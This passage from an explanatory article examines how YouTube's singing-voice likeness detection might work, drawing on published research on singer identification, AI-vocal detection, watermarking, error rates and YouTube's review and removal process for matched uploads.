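The September feature and the December tool also seem to have different purposes. Speaking-voice detection is meant to support face matching, for instance when a fake video shows a creator talking to the camera. The singing detector has to work on songs where the only picture is an album cover. YouTube has not disclosed whether the two share any technology, or whether speaking-voice detection has been released. Enrolling in the face tool therefore may not mean that YouTube is already searching for an artist's singing voice.

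## How software can recognise an imitated singing voice

YouTube has not published its method for recognising an imitated voice. Diab described what vocal likeness detection finds but not how. He told Flynn that the tool builds on the playbook of Content ID, but he was apparently referring to the control it gives artists. Fingerprint matching, which Content ID uses, could not recognise a newly generated vocal.

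YouTube refers to "face and voice templates" on its help page for the face tool, and Rijo describes a face template as a mathematical representation of the face, not a stored photograph. A voice template is probably a set of numbers too. In July 2026, YouTube stated on its page about AI that it was piloting the singing technology it had developed for Content ID with partners. If the December tool was developed from that technology, YouTube has already tried the method on real uploads.

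Researchers have been more open than YouTube about how their systems work. Two of the most relevant papers come from music companies, the French streaming service Deezer and Universal Music Group. Their systems, and those of several university groups, show how software can recognise an imitated singing voice, though YouTube's may work differently.

### Two questions about every vocal

To do what Diab described, software has to determine whether a vocal resembles the enrolled artist's voice and whether AI made it. According to *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, a paper from Universal (Salvi, Koops and Quinton, 2025), researchers have mostly treated these as separate problems, called singer identification and deepfake detection.

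Suppose that Bette Midler enrolled, and that somebody uploaded each of the following.

| Upload | Sounds like Midler? | Made by AI? | Should the tool report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of her own recordings | Yes | No | No |
| The Ford advertisement with a human soundalike | Yes | No | No |
| A new song with an AI imitation of her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A song with an AI voice unlike hers | No | Yes | No |

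The software needs to check both whether a voice sounds like Midler's and whether AI generated it. Voice matching alone would fill her review list with her own records, which fans upload all the time, and would also flag the soundalike, who used no AI. AI detection alone would send her every AI-generated song on YouTube, almost none of which would have anything to do with her.

The face tool already has the first of these problems. YouTube warned on its help page that matches may include real footage of the enrolled person, such as short clips of their videos on other channels. This suggests that the face tool, at least in its experimental phase, was better at recognising a face than at telling whether AI had altered it. If the singing tool has the same weakness, it could show a popular artist thousands of genuine recordings.

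Content ID could remove many of those, since it recognises released recordings. But a match with a released recording doesn't prove that the vocal is genuine, because an AI cover can keep the original backing track. Concert recordings and unreleased demos may have no reference file.

Both answers can also be yes for a song that contains no imitation. A producer might put a real Midler vocal over an AI-generated backing track, or use a sample of her singing in a song where an AI voice sings the rest. So software has to look for signs of AI in the same passage that resembles her, preferably with the vocal separated from the backing track.

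Software also cannot determine from the audio whether the artist agreed to the use of their voice. A singer might use AI to restore high notes they can no longer reach, or invite fans to imitate them, as Grimes did. The result could sound just like an unauthorised imitation, which is a good reason to let the artist review each match.

Universal's system identifies the singer a voice sounds like, but does not report whether the voice is AI-generated. Its first stage is a classifier that separates real from fake singing, which Salvi and colleagues use only to discard crude fakes. They kept this classifier small and its training simple so that good fakes would get past it. A second model then identifies the singer in every recording that passes, real or fake.

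They reason that a crude fake hardly resembles the artist, so it does less harm and has no recognisable singer to identify. This makes sense for many failed imitations, but a vocal can sound artificial and still be recognisable, like the one in the fake Eminem song. A filter that discarded such tracks would miss some of the imitations an artist most wants to find.

### Isolating the voice

Software has to find the singing in a song before it can compare voices. *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2024) describes Deezer's system, for which a simple model sorted three-second stretches of songs into vocal and instrumental. Salvi and colleagues cut about 40% of each track in their training data by removing the stretches without a voice.

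The next step is to separate the vocal from the backing, usually with a neural network trained on songs whose separate studio tracks are available. During training, the network estimates the vocal from the full mix, and the training program adjusts the network until its estimates come close to the real vocal tracks.

Desblancs and colleagues tested whether separating the vocals is necessary by training three versions of their model, one on full mixes, one on separated vocals and one on both. The version trained on full mixes described the band more than the singer. Its description of a whole song was closer to its description of the backing track than to its description of the vocal.

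Relying on the backing music is less of a problem with an artist's ordinary releases, which tend to have similar backing. But an AI cover may put Midler's voice over a heavy metal track, and a model that relies mainly on the guitars will match it to a metal singer. If the backing comes from another star's hit, the model may identify that star instead.

Separation takes a lot of computing, and Desblancs and colleagues note that this makes it hard to use on catalogues of millions of tracks. YouTube would face the same problem with its daily uploads, although most of them presumably aren't songs.

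Salvi and colleagues avoided much of the computation by separating vocals only to prepare their training data. They mixed random backing music and noise into some of the training examples to train the model to ignore them, and later ran it on full mixes. YouTube could also combine the two approaches by checking every upload with a method that needs little computation, then separating the vocal only where that check found some resemblance.

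The software then cuts the audio into short segments. Deezer's are six seconds long and Universal's are ten. This gives the model inputs of equal length and helps it detect a brief imitation in a long video.

Checking more segments also takes more computing. Salvi and colleagues took five ten-second windows from each song, which would cover about 7% of the 12-minute fake Eminem track. That might be enough if the same voice raps throughout, but five windows could easily miss a ten-second imitation in an hour-long video.

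### Turning a voice into numbers

Researchers have worked on singer identification for more than 20 years. Early systems partly suppressed the instruments or rebuilt the vocal from its melody. They then calculated features that describe the broad shape of a sound's spectrum and passed them to a classifier. Better separation software later let researchers analyse the isolated vocals, and voice embeddings from neural networks have largely replaced the hand-designed features.

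In Deezer's system, a six-second segment starts as 96,000 measurements of the sound wave. Software converts these into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each range of frequencies is at each moment, with 128 frequency bands and 240 time steps. A neural network reduces the picture to 2,048 numbers, called the voice embedding. An individual number may not correspond to any quality a listener could name, such as breathiness.

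The network learns to give similar embeddings to segments by the same singer through training on pairs. Desblancs and colleagues used 181,989 songs by 25,929 singers. Each training batch contained 128 pairs of segments, and the two segments in a pair came from different songs by the same singer. For each segment, the training program checked whether the network rated its partner as more similar than the 254 segments by other singers. It calculated a penalty as follows:

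penalty = −ln( e^(p/0.2) ÷ [e^(p/0.2) + the sum of e^(s/0.2) over the other segments] )

Here p is the segment's similarity to its partner, and s is its similarity to each of the others. With only two other segments, the penalty is about 0.1 if p is 0.8 and both values of s are 0.2. If one of the other singers' segments also scores 0.8, the penalty rises to about 0.72. The program adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, so singers whom the network still confuses cause the largest adjustments. Dividing by 0.2 strengthens that effect by magnifying small differences in similarity.

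The two segments in a pair usually differ in melody, words and key, so the singer's voice is a much better clue for matching them. The backing can also be a good clue if an artist always records with the same kind of band, which is why the version trained on full mixes came to rely on it.

Salvi and colleagues instead trained Universal's network to name the singer in a ten-second excerpt, using a private collection of 134,826 tracks by 2,000 singers. For new audio, they used the numbers in the network's last internal layer as the embedding, rather than the name it would have given. They also shifted the pitch of some training examples by up to two semitones, which discouraged the network from associating a singer with particular keys.

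Both networks were trained only on real recordings. This is practical because few artists have both real and imitated recordings available, and YouTube could enrol a new singer without retraining the network. But neither network was trained on the kind of imitated voices it would have to recognise in AI vocals. Desblancs and colleagues suggest adding a few cloned voices to the training. YouTube could make these with Google's music generator, though it would be wise to ask the artists first.

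### Why singing is harder than speech

Much of this technology comes from systems that recognise speakers, which is easier than recognising singers. A speaking voice usually stays within a fairly narrow pitch range, while a singer may cover two octaves in one song and switch from full voice to falsetto, which changes the timbre. As a result, two notes sung by the same person can differ more than the same note sung by two people.

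In hip-hop, pop and electronic music, producers often change the voice further with reverb or a vocoder, an effect that can make a voice sound robotic. Desblancs and colleagues point out that such effects can change a voice's timbre substantially. An imitator could also add them to confuse the software, although an effect strong enough to do that might spoil the resemblance for listeners too.

Harmonies cause a different problem because ordinary separation software extracts the singing from the mix without separating the singers. A lead vocal and two harmony parts come out as one signal, and its embedding may not closely resemble that of any of the three voices alone.

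Desblancs and colleagues suspect that changes in style, mixing or the voice itself make singers with many songs harder to recognise. An artist who started at 20 and is now 70 might need several templates, because an average of the young and old voices could match neither well. YouTube has not disclosed whether an artist can have more than one template.

### Comparing a segment with the artist's template

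Speaker-recognition systems work in two phases, which *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) calls enrolment and verification. During enrolment, software computes an embedding from a reference clip and stores it as the person's template. During verification, it computes an embedding from a new clip and compares it with the template. Verification normally checks one claimed identity, as when a customer phones a bank, but a tool for YouTube would have to compare each upload with every enrolled artist.

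The usual measure for the comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers if one draws them as arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The symbol ‖a‖ stands for the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

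If a template is (3, 4) and a segment is (4, 3), multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. A segment of (4, −3) would give 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity would be 0. A segment of (8, 6) would also score 0.96, because it points the same way as (4, 3) and length doesn't affect the score.

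Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Comparing one of Deezer's embeddings with 1,000 artists would take about two million multiplications, which a modern processor can do almost instantly. Separating the vocal and computing the embedding take much more computation, but the software has to do them only once per segment, however many artists have enrolled.

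For the last step in their tests, Deezer's researchers instead trained a further network to choose the singer from a fixed list. That suits a test in which the singer is always on the list, but most YouTube uploads contain no enrolled artist, and such a network would still name one. Universal's method of measuring the distance to stored reference voices fits YouTube's task better, because the software can report no match when none of those voices is close enough.

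The software still has to combine the segments into one result. Deezer's system matches each segment to a singer and picks the singer with the most matches. Universal's system averages the embeddings of its five windows and compares the average with the stored voices.

The choice matters most for duets. Suppose a singer imitates Midler in four of a song's six segments, and another singer takes the third and fifth. The segments score 0.81, 0.78, 0.35, 0.80, 0.33 and 0.79 against Midler's template, an average of 0.64. Software that reports only averages above 0.7 would miss the imitation, but a rule that requires three segments above 0.7 would catch it. However, a longer video has more segments that could score above 0.7 by accident, so the required number should probably rise with the video's length.

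The 0.7 in this example is the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false matches but more missed imitations, and lowering it does the opposite. YouTube has not disclosed its threshold or whether it uses the same one for all artists. Varying it could make sense, because a singer whose voice resembles many others needs a stricter threshold than one with a distinctive voice.

A threshold set from real recordings alone can be too high to catch some AI imitations. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), which examined professional voice actors' speech, found that a clone can score high on one measure of similarity and still fall below a threshold set on real voices. The embeddings of synthetic voices had shifted away from those of the real ones, and differences in recording quality or in the words spoken did not explain the shift. If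 singing behaves the same way, YouTube would need to use AI imitations as well when setting its threshold, or it could miss some that sound very close to the artist.

### Telling synthetic singing from recorded singing

A voice match can't show whether AI made the vocal, because an imitation is meant to sound like the real voice. To tell real vocals from AI ones, researchers train a second model on recordings labelled real or fake. The model gives each clip a score, and the training program adjusts the model until real and fake clips get clearly different scores.

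Research on detecting fake singing grew rapidly around 2024. SingFake, an early dataset of real and fake singing, led to a competition called the Singing Voice Deepfake Detection (SVDD) Challenge 2024. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe its two tracks in *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection*. One track used vocals that the organisers had collected under controlled conditions, and the other used real and AI-generated songs from the internet.

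The controlled dataset, CtrSVDD, has more than 220,000 clips. Hurt and Yang (2026) explain in *Which Layer to Trust?* that the fakes in its training clips come from eight synthesis methods, while those in the test come from six others, including a commercial singing synthesiser. The split matters because new generators appear all the time, and a classifier that had only memorised the quirks of the eight training methods could detect their fakes very well but miss those from a new generator.

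The quirks come largely from the software that produces the final sound wave. Many singing systems first generate a rough description of the sound, such as a spectrogram, which a separate waveform generator turns into audio. The generator has to produce tens of thousands of values per second and fill in details the description leaves out, such as how the overtones line up from one instant to the next. Errors in those details may be too small to hear but still form a pattern that a classifier can find.

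Chen and colleagues report that such traces are spread unevenly over the spectrum. Earlier work on speech found useful traces in the low overtones and in the noise left at high frequencies. Singing has more high-frequency sound to examine, because its overtones and breath sounds reach well above the range that matters for understanding speech.

Many detectors never receive that part of the sound. Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a detector that takes 16,000 measurements per second receives nothing above 8 kHz. That is enough for speech, but music files usually have 44,100 measurements per second, which covers frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, about the limit of human hearing.

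Chen and colleagues therefore built a detector for the full frequency range. One network examines the whole spectrogram of a four-second vocal clip. Each of the others examines one frequency band, such as a quarter of the range, so that loud low notes don't hide faint traces at higher frequencies. The researchers tried several ways of combining the results, from averaging them to training the first network to reproduce the others' results. The last option suits a large site because only one network has to run on each upload.

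A possible weakness is that compressed audio often loses its highest frequencies first. YouTube can analyse the uploaded file before compressing it, but it can't recover anything the uploader's software has already discarded.

The other main approach starts with a network already trained on a large amount of speech. Engineers hide parts of recordings and train the network to predict what is missing. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because nobody has to label the recordings. XEUS, one of two such networks that Hurt and Yang tested, learned from over a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages.

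Hurt and Yang left these networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on their output, using the labelled clips from CtrSVDD. Each network produces a description of the audio, and the classifier learns which features of that description distinguish fake singing. This needs much less labelled data than training a large network from scratch. Each of XEUS's 19 layers produces a different description of the sound. To work out which to use, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each layer and another on a mixture of them all.

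Most of these speech networks take audio at 16,000 measurements per second or less, so they miss the high frequencies in singing that Chen and colleagues wanted to keep. A detector could combine the two methods, but running both would take more computing.

Separating the vocal can also interfere with this kind of detection. Separation software is a neural network that produces new audio, and it may leave its own traces in a real vocal or blur the traces of synthesis in a fake one. A classifier that will be used on separated vocals should be trained on them too. The same applies to vocals processed with noise removal or heavy pitch correction, which many human singers use.

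YouTube already has software that detects AI use, and may label a video automatically if the uploader did not disclose it. The uploader can't remove the label if YouTube is highly confident in the detection. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks using its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks. YouTube has not said whether vocal likeness detection uses any of these.

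A detector designed to find fully AI-generated tracks would be a poor substitute for one that examines the vocal, because it can correctly classify a song with an AI-swapped voice as partly human.

If YouTube uses two separate models, it can run them in either order. Only uploads that pass both would produce a match, so the order affects the amount of computation but not the result. Comparing voices first would probably save more computation if few uploads resemble an enrolled artist, because the AI classifier would only need to run on those few.

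### What watermarks can add

Software can check for a deliberately added watermark instead of guessing from accidental traces. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one program embeds an inaudible pattern in the audio and a matching detector recovers it. The pattern tends to survive later processing of the file.

Google's watermarking system is called SynthID. Smithsonian Magazine reported that songs from Dream Track, YouTube's 2023 experiment with artists' voices, would carry an inaudible watermark identifying them as AI-generated. Google's Lyria model produced those songs, so Google could add the watermark when it generated the audio.

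Finding the pattern is strong evidence that AI made at least part of the recording. It doesn't show whose voice the recording imitates, so the software still has to compare voices. It also may not show that the vocal is artificial, because somebody could generate a backing track with Lyria and sing over it.

A missing watermark proves very little. Only some generators apply SynthID, and a rival company may use a different watermark or none. Someone who runs voice conversion software on their own computer can choose a program that adds no watermark, or remove the watermarking step if the code is public. Watermarks are therefore most useful for catching people who use mainstream generators.

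Artists could also watermark their own recordings. *Silence-the-Mimic* notes that watermarks often survive voice cloning, so an imitation made from a marked recording may carry the artist's mark. That would help show where the voice came from, even if the imitator's software added no watermark. However, anyone who wants to clone an established singer can avoid the mark by using unmarked albums already in circulation.

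## How often voice matching can be wrong

YouTube has published no error rate for vocal likeness detection, so the best evidence comes from research on similar systems. Researchers have mostly tested voice matching and AI detection separately. Their results range from under 2% error to no better than guessing, and depend largely on how closely the test audio resembles the audio the software was trained on.

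Most of these studies report an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% can be set to label 5% of real clips as fake and 5% of fake clips as real. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. For singer recognition, the two errors are matching recordings by different singers and failing to match recordings by the same singer.

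### Recognising the artist in a cloned voice

Desblancs and colleagues at Deezer tested their singer embeddings on 377 tracks from YouTube that used cloned voices of 67 popular singers. They trained classifiers on real recordings of between 100 and 1,000 singers, always including those 67, and counted how often the classifiers named the singer whose voice had been cloned.

The version that used separated vocals named the right singer for 65.8% of voice clones with 100 singers to choose from, and for 33.4% with 800. The version trained on full mixes was right for 40.1% of clones with 100 singers and 12.7% with 800. On real recordings, the version that used separated vocals was right 80.9% of the time with 700 singers to choose from.

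These figures don't predict how many imitations YouTube would find, partly because picking one singer out of 800 is harder than deciding whether a track resembles a particular artist.

Salvi and colleagues tested Universal Music Group's system, which compares recordings with stored voices. They measured an equal error rate of 4.31% on real recordings from the private catalogue they had used for training. The rate was 15.56% on Artist20, a public collection of real recordings, and 19.24% on 247 tracks from social media, about half of which were fakes of six artists.

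Most of that increase appeared before the test included any fakes. Unfamiliar recordings seem to have raised the error rate more than cloning did, and YouTube receives unfamiliar recordings constantly. Filtering out crude fakes beforehand lowered the rate from 19.24% to 15.55%, but the lower figure covers only the tracks that passed the filter, so an imitation the filter discarded doesn't count as a miss.

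Error rates varied widely with the quality of the clone. Salvi and colleagues also tested unaccompanied vocals from 13 synthesis methods. For six methods, the equal error rate was between 8.8% and 14.9%, about as good as the 10.7% on real singing. For five others it was above 30%, and the researchers found by listening that many of those clones barely resembled the singer. Better imitations may therefore be easier to match to an artist, even if they are harder to recognise as AI.

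### Telling AI singing from real singing

Early detectors of fake speech did about as well as chance on full songs. *SingFake* (Zang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four of them on real and fake songs from the internet. Their equal error rates were between 0.8% and 7% on speech, but between 45% and 58% on full songs by six singers. Separating the vocals lowered the rate to about 38% for two of the detectors but left the other two above 50%.

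Training the same four designs on songs made them much more accurate. The best had an error rate of 8.23% on singers who were not in its training data. But none got below 38.5% on a set of mostly Persian songs, which differed from the training songs in both language and musical style. The software that prepared the clips may have been part of the problem, because it tended to mistake string instruments for voices.

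Speech detectors have improved since. *Alethia* (2026) describes a family of detectors that had never trained on fake singing. The larger of two versions reached 10.8% on the test clips from CtrSVDD, the controlled dataset of unaccompanied vocals, and beat a basic detector trained on singing by three percentage points. Singing still seems to be harder than speech. *From Talking to Singing* (2026) tested two existing detectors on 500 talking and 500 singing videos of the same people, all made with one generator. Both detectors did clearly worse on the singing. They examine the picture as well as the sound, so the result is only indirect evidence about songs.

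The best-known results come from the 2024 singing deepfake competition, which 47 teams entered. *SVDD 2024* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner had an equal error rate of 1.65% on clean vocals from five synthesis methods that were absent from the training data. On a sixth method, the commercial program ACE Studio, the top eight teams all had equal error rates of about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

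The organisers left ACE Studio out of the official ranking. Its maker had supplied the real recordings for that part of the test and may have processed them differently from the rest, so the generator alone may not explain the poor results. Even so, a team could win with an error rate below 2% and still do no better than guessing on one commercial product.

No team had submitted results for songs from the internet when Zhang and colleagues wrote. The best of the organisers' own systems had equal error rates of 6.09% on the main test and 14.91% on the Persian songs. By April 2026, Chen and colleagues had reduced these to 1.58% and 7.45% by running their full-frequency detector on separated vocals.

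Those records came from two different versions of the detector. The first had an error rate of 1.58% on the main test but 8.77% on the Persian songs. The second had an error rate of 7.45% on the Persian songs and 3.75% on the main test. The Persian test had just 327 clips, so the second version's true error rate on Persian songs could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

### Unfamiliar music, compression and backing tracks

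The largest recent test covers the detection of AI music in general, not the identification of the voice in it. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks, with AI music from ten generators including Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria. The best detectors averaged between 99.5% and 99.8% accuracy across human and AI tracks. When the researchers left one generator out of the training data and tested the detectors on its music, the strongest designs often stayed above 95%.

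The same detectors did far worse on unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues ran them on 8,672 tracks from before 2010, which predate modern generators. AST, which was nearly perfect in the main test, labelled about 20% of them as AI. Most of the others mislabelled more than 40%. A simpler detector from Deezer mislabelled only 5.6%, but it missed many AI tracks from generators absent from its training data.

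Fans upload old recordings to YouTube, so a voice tool with a similar weakness could report a singer's early albums as imitations of the singer.

Compression affected some detectors much more than others. After ordinary MP3 compression, AST missed 24.9% of AI tracks, while four other designs missed fewer than 1%. Ircam Amplify, a commercial detector, missed 28.9% of AI tracks in the main test and 63.6% in a sample of MP3 files.

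Newer compression methods called neural codecs could cause a different problem. They use a neural network to compress and rebuild audio, which can leave traces in a real recording like those in synthetic sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven such codecs to three collections of speech and found that detection became much worse, especially for detectors that had come to rely on codec traces as a sign of forgery. If singing detectors rely on similar traces, compression alone could make a genuine vocal look artificial.

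Deezer has also tested mixtures of human and AI sound, which matter most for AI covers. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, took 150 songs and passed the vocals, the backing or both through a neural codec to simulate AI generation. Their detector for fully AI-generated music made no mistakes on songs that were entirely real or entirely simulated AI.

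The detector was tested on songs with simulated AI vocals over a real backing track, the same combination as in an AI cover that keeps the original backing track. It flagged only 55% of these songs with the vocals at their original volume, and 12% with the vocals turned down by 12 decibels, to a quarter of their amplitude.

Separating the vocals before checking them introduced a different error. When a real vocal had a simulated AI backing track, the detector labeled the vocal as AI in 94.7% of songs, apparently because separation had spread traces of the backing into it. Rigaud and colleagues then reduced that error to 26.2% with a method that checks the full mix and accounts for how loud the vocals are at each moment. The separation software had been trained on the same songs, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

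### Why most matches could be wrong

A low error rate can still produce mostly false matches, because imitations of any one artist are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that YouTube receives 1,000,000 uploads, that 100 of them imitate one enrolled artist, and that the system finds 95 of those. The system could falsely match any of the other 999,900 uploads.

| False match rate | False matches | Imitations found | Share of matches that are right |
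|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58% | About 15,800 | 95 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 95 | 90% |

In the middle row, the share of matches that are correct is 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000), or about 9%, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of innocent uploads. The first row uses the best equal error rate that Chen and colleagues achieved on internet songs, which would be far too high as a false match rate for YouTube.

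Requiring uploads to pass both a voice check and an AI check reduces false matches. If each check wrongly passes 1% of uploads and the errors are unrelated, only 0.01% wrongly pass both, or about 100 in a million uploads. If the checks also found about 100 true matches, roughly half of all matches would be right.

The threshold therefore has to be much stricter than the one that gives the equal error rate, but a stricter threshold also misses more imitations. If cutting false matches from 1,000 to 10 also reduced the imitations found from 95 to 70, the artist would have a far more useful list, but 25 more imitations would go undetected.

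The published studies can't show how large that drawback would be, partly because their tests are too small. The main test Chen and colleagues used has 2,849 real clips, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.035%, 35 times the rate in the table's last row. YouTube could measure much lower rates on its own uploads.

The right threshold also depends on how famous the artist is. If only one upload in a million imitates a little-known singer, even a 0.001% false match rate produces about ten wrong matches for every right one. At the same setting, a star's matches could be much more reliable because more uploads imitate the star.

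Human review makes a looser threshold practical, within limits. At 30 seconds per match, checking the 1,095 matches in the middle row would take about nine hours, while checking the 105 in the last row would take less than one. A busy artist may stop checking if the list is long. If it is short and mostly accurate, the artist may start requesting removals without listening.

Desblancs and colleagues argue that a system like theirs should never be the justification for removing a song, because it often returns false matches. YouTube's decision to let the artist choose what to do with each match is consistent with that advice. But artists will catch some mistakes more easily than others, because they can usually tell whether they sang a song but may not be able to tell whether another voice belongs to a machine or to a person who sounds like them.

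### Who the errors affect

Human soundalikes have the most to lose from a false match. A tribute singer, or a sibling with a similar voice, may match the artist's voice in the voice check, which leaves the AI check as their only protection. The artist who reviews the match will hear what sounds like their own voice singing something they never recorded, and may reasonably conclude that AI made it. The uploader would then have to contest the claim.

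A soundalike who sings over an AI-generated backing track is at even greater risk of being wrongly flagged, because Deezer's detectors often mistook real vocals for AI in that setting. None of these studies reports separate results for tribute acts or relatives, so nobody has measured the size of the risk.

The AI check is also the only thing that keeps the artist's own recordings from being flagged. Heavy pitch correction, a vocoder or noise removal could make a genuine vocal look synthetic. The artist should recognise such a recording, so the mistake usually just wastes time. It is more serious if a representative who doesn't know about an old demo or a guest appearance requests its removal.

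If someone makes an AI song in a voice that was not meant to resemble anyone, only the voice check protects them from a false match, because they did use AI. They may never have heard of the artist named in the match.

Missed imitations mainly hurt the artist, who may not learn of a fake until fans mention it. Short clips are one likely gap. Rigaud and colleagues' detector caught 99.7% of ten-second pieces of fully AI-generated music and wrongly flagged 0.025% of real pieces. With one-second pieces, it caught 96.9% and wrongly flagged 2%, about eighty times the earlier rate of false alarms. A tool that ignored very short passages to avoid these false alarms would miss brief imitations. Quiet background vocals and unfamiliar generators are also likely gaps, judging by the 12% detection rate and the ACE Studio result.

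Some artists are also harder to recognise than others. In a test with 1,500 real singers, the Deezer system's top five matches included the right singer for about 86% of country and folk tracks, 73% of hip-hop and pop tracks, and 42% of electronic tracks. In another comparison with the same number of singers, its top match was right 68.1% of the time for artists with five to nine training tracks and 51.5% for those with 20 or more. Artists with long careers in heavily processed pop, including many of the stars people most want to imitate, may therefore be harder to recognise.

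Language had no clear effect on how well Deezer's system recognised singers. The results on Persian songs suggest that the AI check could still work less well for music unlike its training data. People can also alter their uploads to avoid detection, and published detectors do not reliably catch these altered uploads.

### What the face tool has shown in use

YouTube has released little evidence of how well face likeness detection works. As of April 2026, its help page had no figures for matches, removals or errors. YouTube warns there that matches can include genuine footage and that the tool can miss altered videos. It asks people to report missed videos through its privacy complaint process.

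YouTube also tells people who see few or no matches that this is normal and means it has found no unauthorised use of their face. But an artist with an empty list can't tell whether there are no fakes or the software missed them.

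## What happens to an upload after a match

YouTube does not remove a video because of a vocal likeness match unless the artist or a representative requests it, and it may refuse the request. YouTube reviews each removal request made through the face tool and refuses some, and it has not announced a different policy for singing.

YouTube has not published the singing tool's review screen, its removal criteria or the notice an uploader gets. The best available guides are the face tool, YouTube's privacy guidelines and the likeness claims YouTube described in August 2026. As a test case, suppose Eminem has enrolled, the tool covers rap, and somebody uploads the fake Eminem song again with the same title and disclaimer.

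### Reviewing the match

In the face tool, matches appear in a list called "For review" in YouTube Studio. The enrolled person can filter it by a video's views or a channel's subscribers, which would let Eminem's staff start with the imitations that reach the most people. YouTube offers three actions for each video:

- Submit a likeness removal request, which starts a complaint under the privacy guidelines.
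- Submit a copyright removal request, if the video copies something the person owns.
- Move the video to an archive. This takes it off the list but leaves it live, and the person can still file a privacy complaint about it later.

If the singing tool works the same way, "leave it up" presumably means archiving the match, and the artist could still object to the fan's song later.

The copyright option would be useful for AI covers that keep an existing backing track, although the right to complain would usually belong to a label. Of the two requests, only a copyright request could remove a genuine recording, such as a concert bootleg that the tool reports by mistake. YouTube tells users of the face tool that it can't remove real footage of them under its privacy rules. A copyright request also reveals more about the person who files it. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*,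 the law requires the company to share certain information with the uploader, so an artist concerned about this can have a lawyer file instead.

GeekRadar's concern about evidence applies at this stage. The face tool shows the detected video, but YouTube's instructions don't mention a similarity score or a timestamp for the face. An artist would need a timestamp to find a ten-second imitation in an hour-long mix, though hardly when one voice raps for 12 minutes. YouTube also asks people who file privacy complaints to give timestamps.

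An artist can retract a request through a link in YouTube's confirmation email, for instance if the uploader turns out to be a human soundalike or to have had permission.

### How YouTube judges a removal request

Diab did not say what standard applies to removal requests about singing. For the face tool, YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* limits removal to matches that violate the privacy guidelines. Those guidelines already cover AI content that sounds like a person, so they probably apply to singing too. YouTube could instead use the separate procedure it promised its music partners in 2023.

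As of May 2026, YouTube listed six factors it considers when someone complains about AI content. The table shows how they apply to the fake Eminem song.

| YouTube considers whether | The fake Eminem song |
|---|---|
| The content is altered or synthetic | Almost certainly, since Eminem had nothing to do with it and the vocal sounds artificial |
| The uploader discloses this to viewers | Only partly, since the description called it fan-made but the video had no AI label |
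| Others can identify the person | Yes, from his name and one of his song titles |
| The content is realistic | Probably, since some commenters took it for a real release |
| It has parody, satire or other public interest value | No obvious sign of any |
| It features a well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as crime, violence or an endorsement | He is well known, and the rest depends on the lyrics |

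I expect this request to succeed, but YouTube has not published how it weighs the six considerations. In 2023, YouTube wrote that there might be "a higher bar" when content features a well-known person, which could make removal harder for Eminem than for an unknown rapper. But the sixth consideration seems to favour stars, because a fake endorsement does more damage when people recognise the voice.

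YouTube also requires a voice to sound realistic before it will remove the upload. An AI voice that is recognisably Eminem's but cartoonish might therefore stay up, even though the software could match it.

Identification may be the hardest condition for lesser-known singers to meet. YouTube requires the video to contain enough information for other people to recognise the person, and warns that recognising yourself is not enough. Suppose someone clones the voice of a folk singer with 2,000 listeners and uses it on a song under an invented name. The singer would recognise the voice and the software might match it, but a reviewer could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone else would recognise it. YouTube has not explained whether a match from the singing tool would be enough to meet this condition.

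An AI label can help the uploader because YouTube takes disclosure into account, but it does not give them permission to use the voice. YouTube also adds labels itself, according to its *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, so a video may end up with a similar label whether or not the uploader disclosed the AI use.

### Who can complain, and how long the uploader has

Normally the person whose voice or image appears has to make the complaint. YouTube also accepts complaints from a legal representative or a parent, and makes exceptions for vulnerable people and people without internet access. It refuses complaints from companies, colleagues and employees.

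A record label therefore can't complain in its own name about an imitation of one of its singers. In the face tool, however, a label employee can file a request, but only if they have an editing role on the singer's channel. The singing tool must have some similar exception, since Diab wrote that it is for artists and their representatives.

Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* reported that under the 2024 rules YouTube might give an uploader 48 hours to remove the content before reviewing the complaint. By May 2026 the guidelines no longer set a fixed period, and YouTube gave uploaders time only "at our discretion".

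If YouTube gives the uploader time to respond, they can delete the video, which closes the complaint, or edit it. The guidelines suggest the Trim and Blur tools, though blurring doesn't affect a voice. Trimming would work for a ten-second imitation in a long video, but cutting the vocal out of the Eminem song would leave very little. Making the video private doesn't count as removal, because the uploader could make it public again.

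### What a likeness claim does

A likeness claim is a restriction YouTube shows on an upload because someone alleges that it contains an AI version of a person's face or voice. On 19 August 2026, YouTube announced that it would list these claims next to Content ID claims and rename the "Copyright" menu on a video's details page to "Claims". According to Social Media Today, YouTube told creators it wanted to make it "explicitly clear why a notice has been applied to your video".

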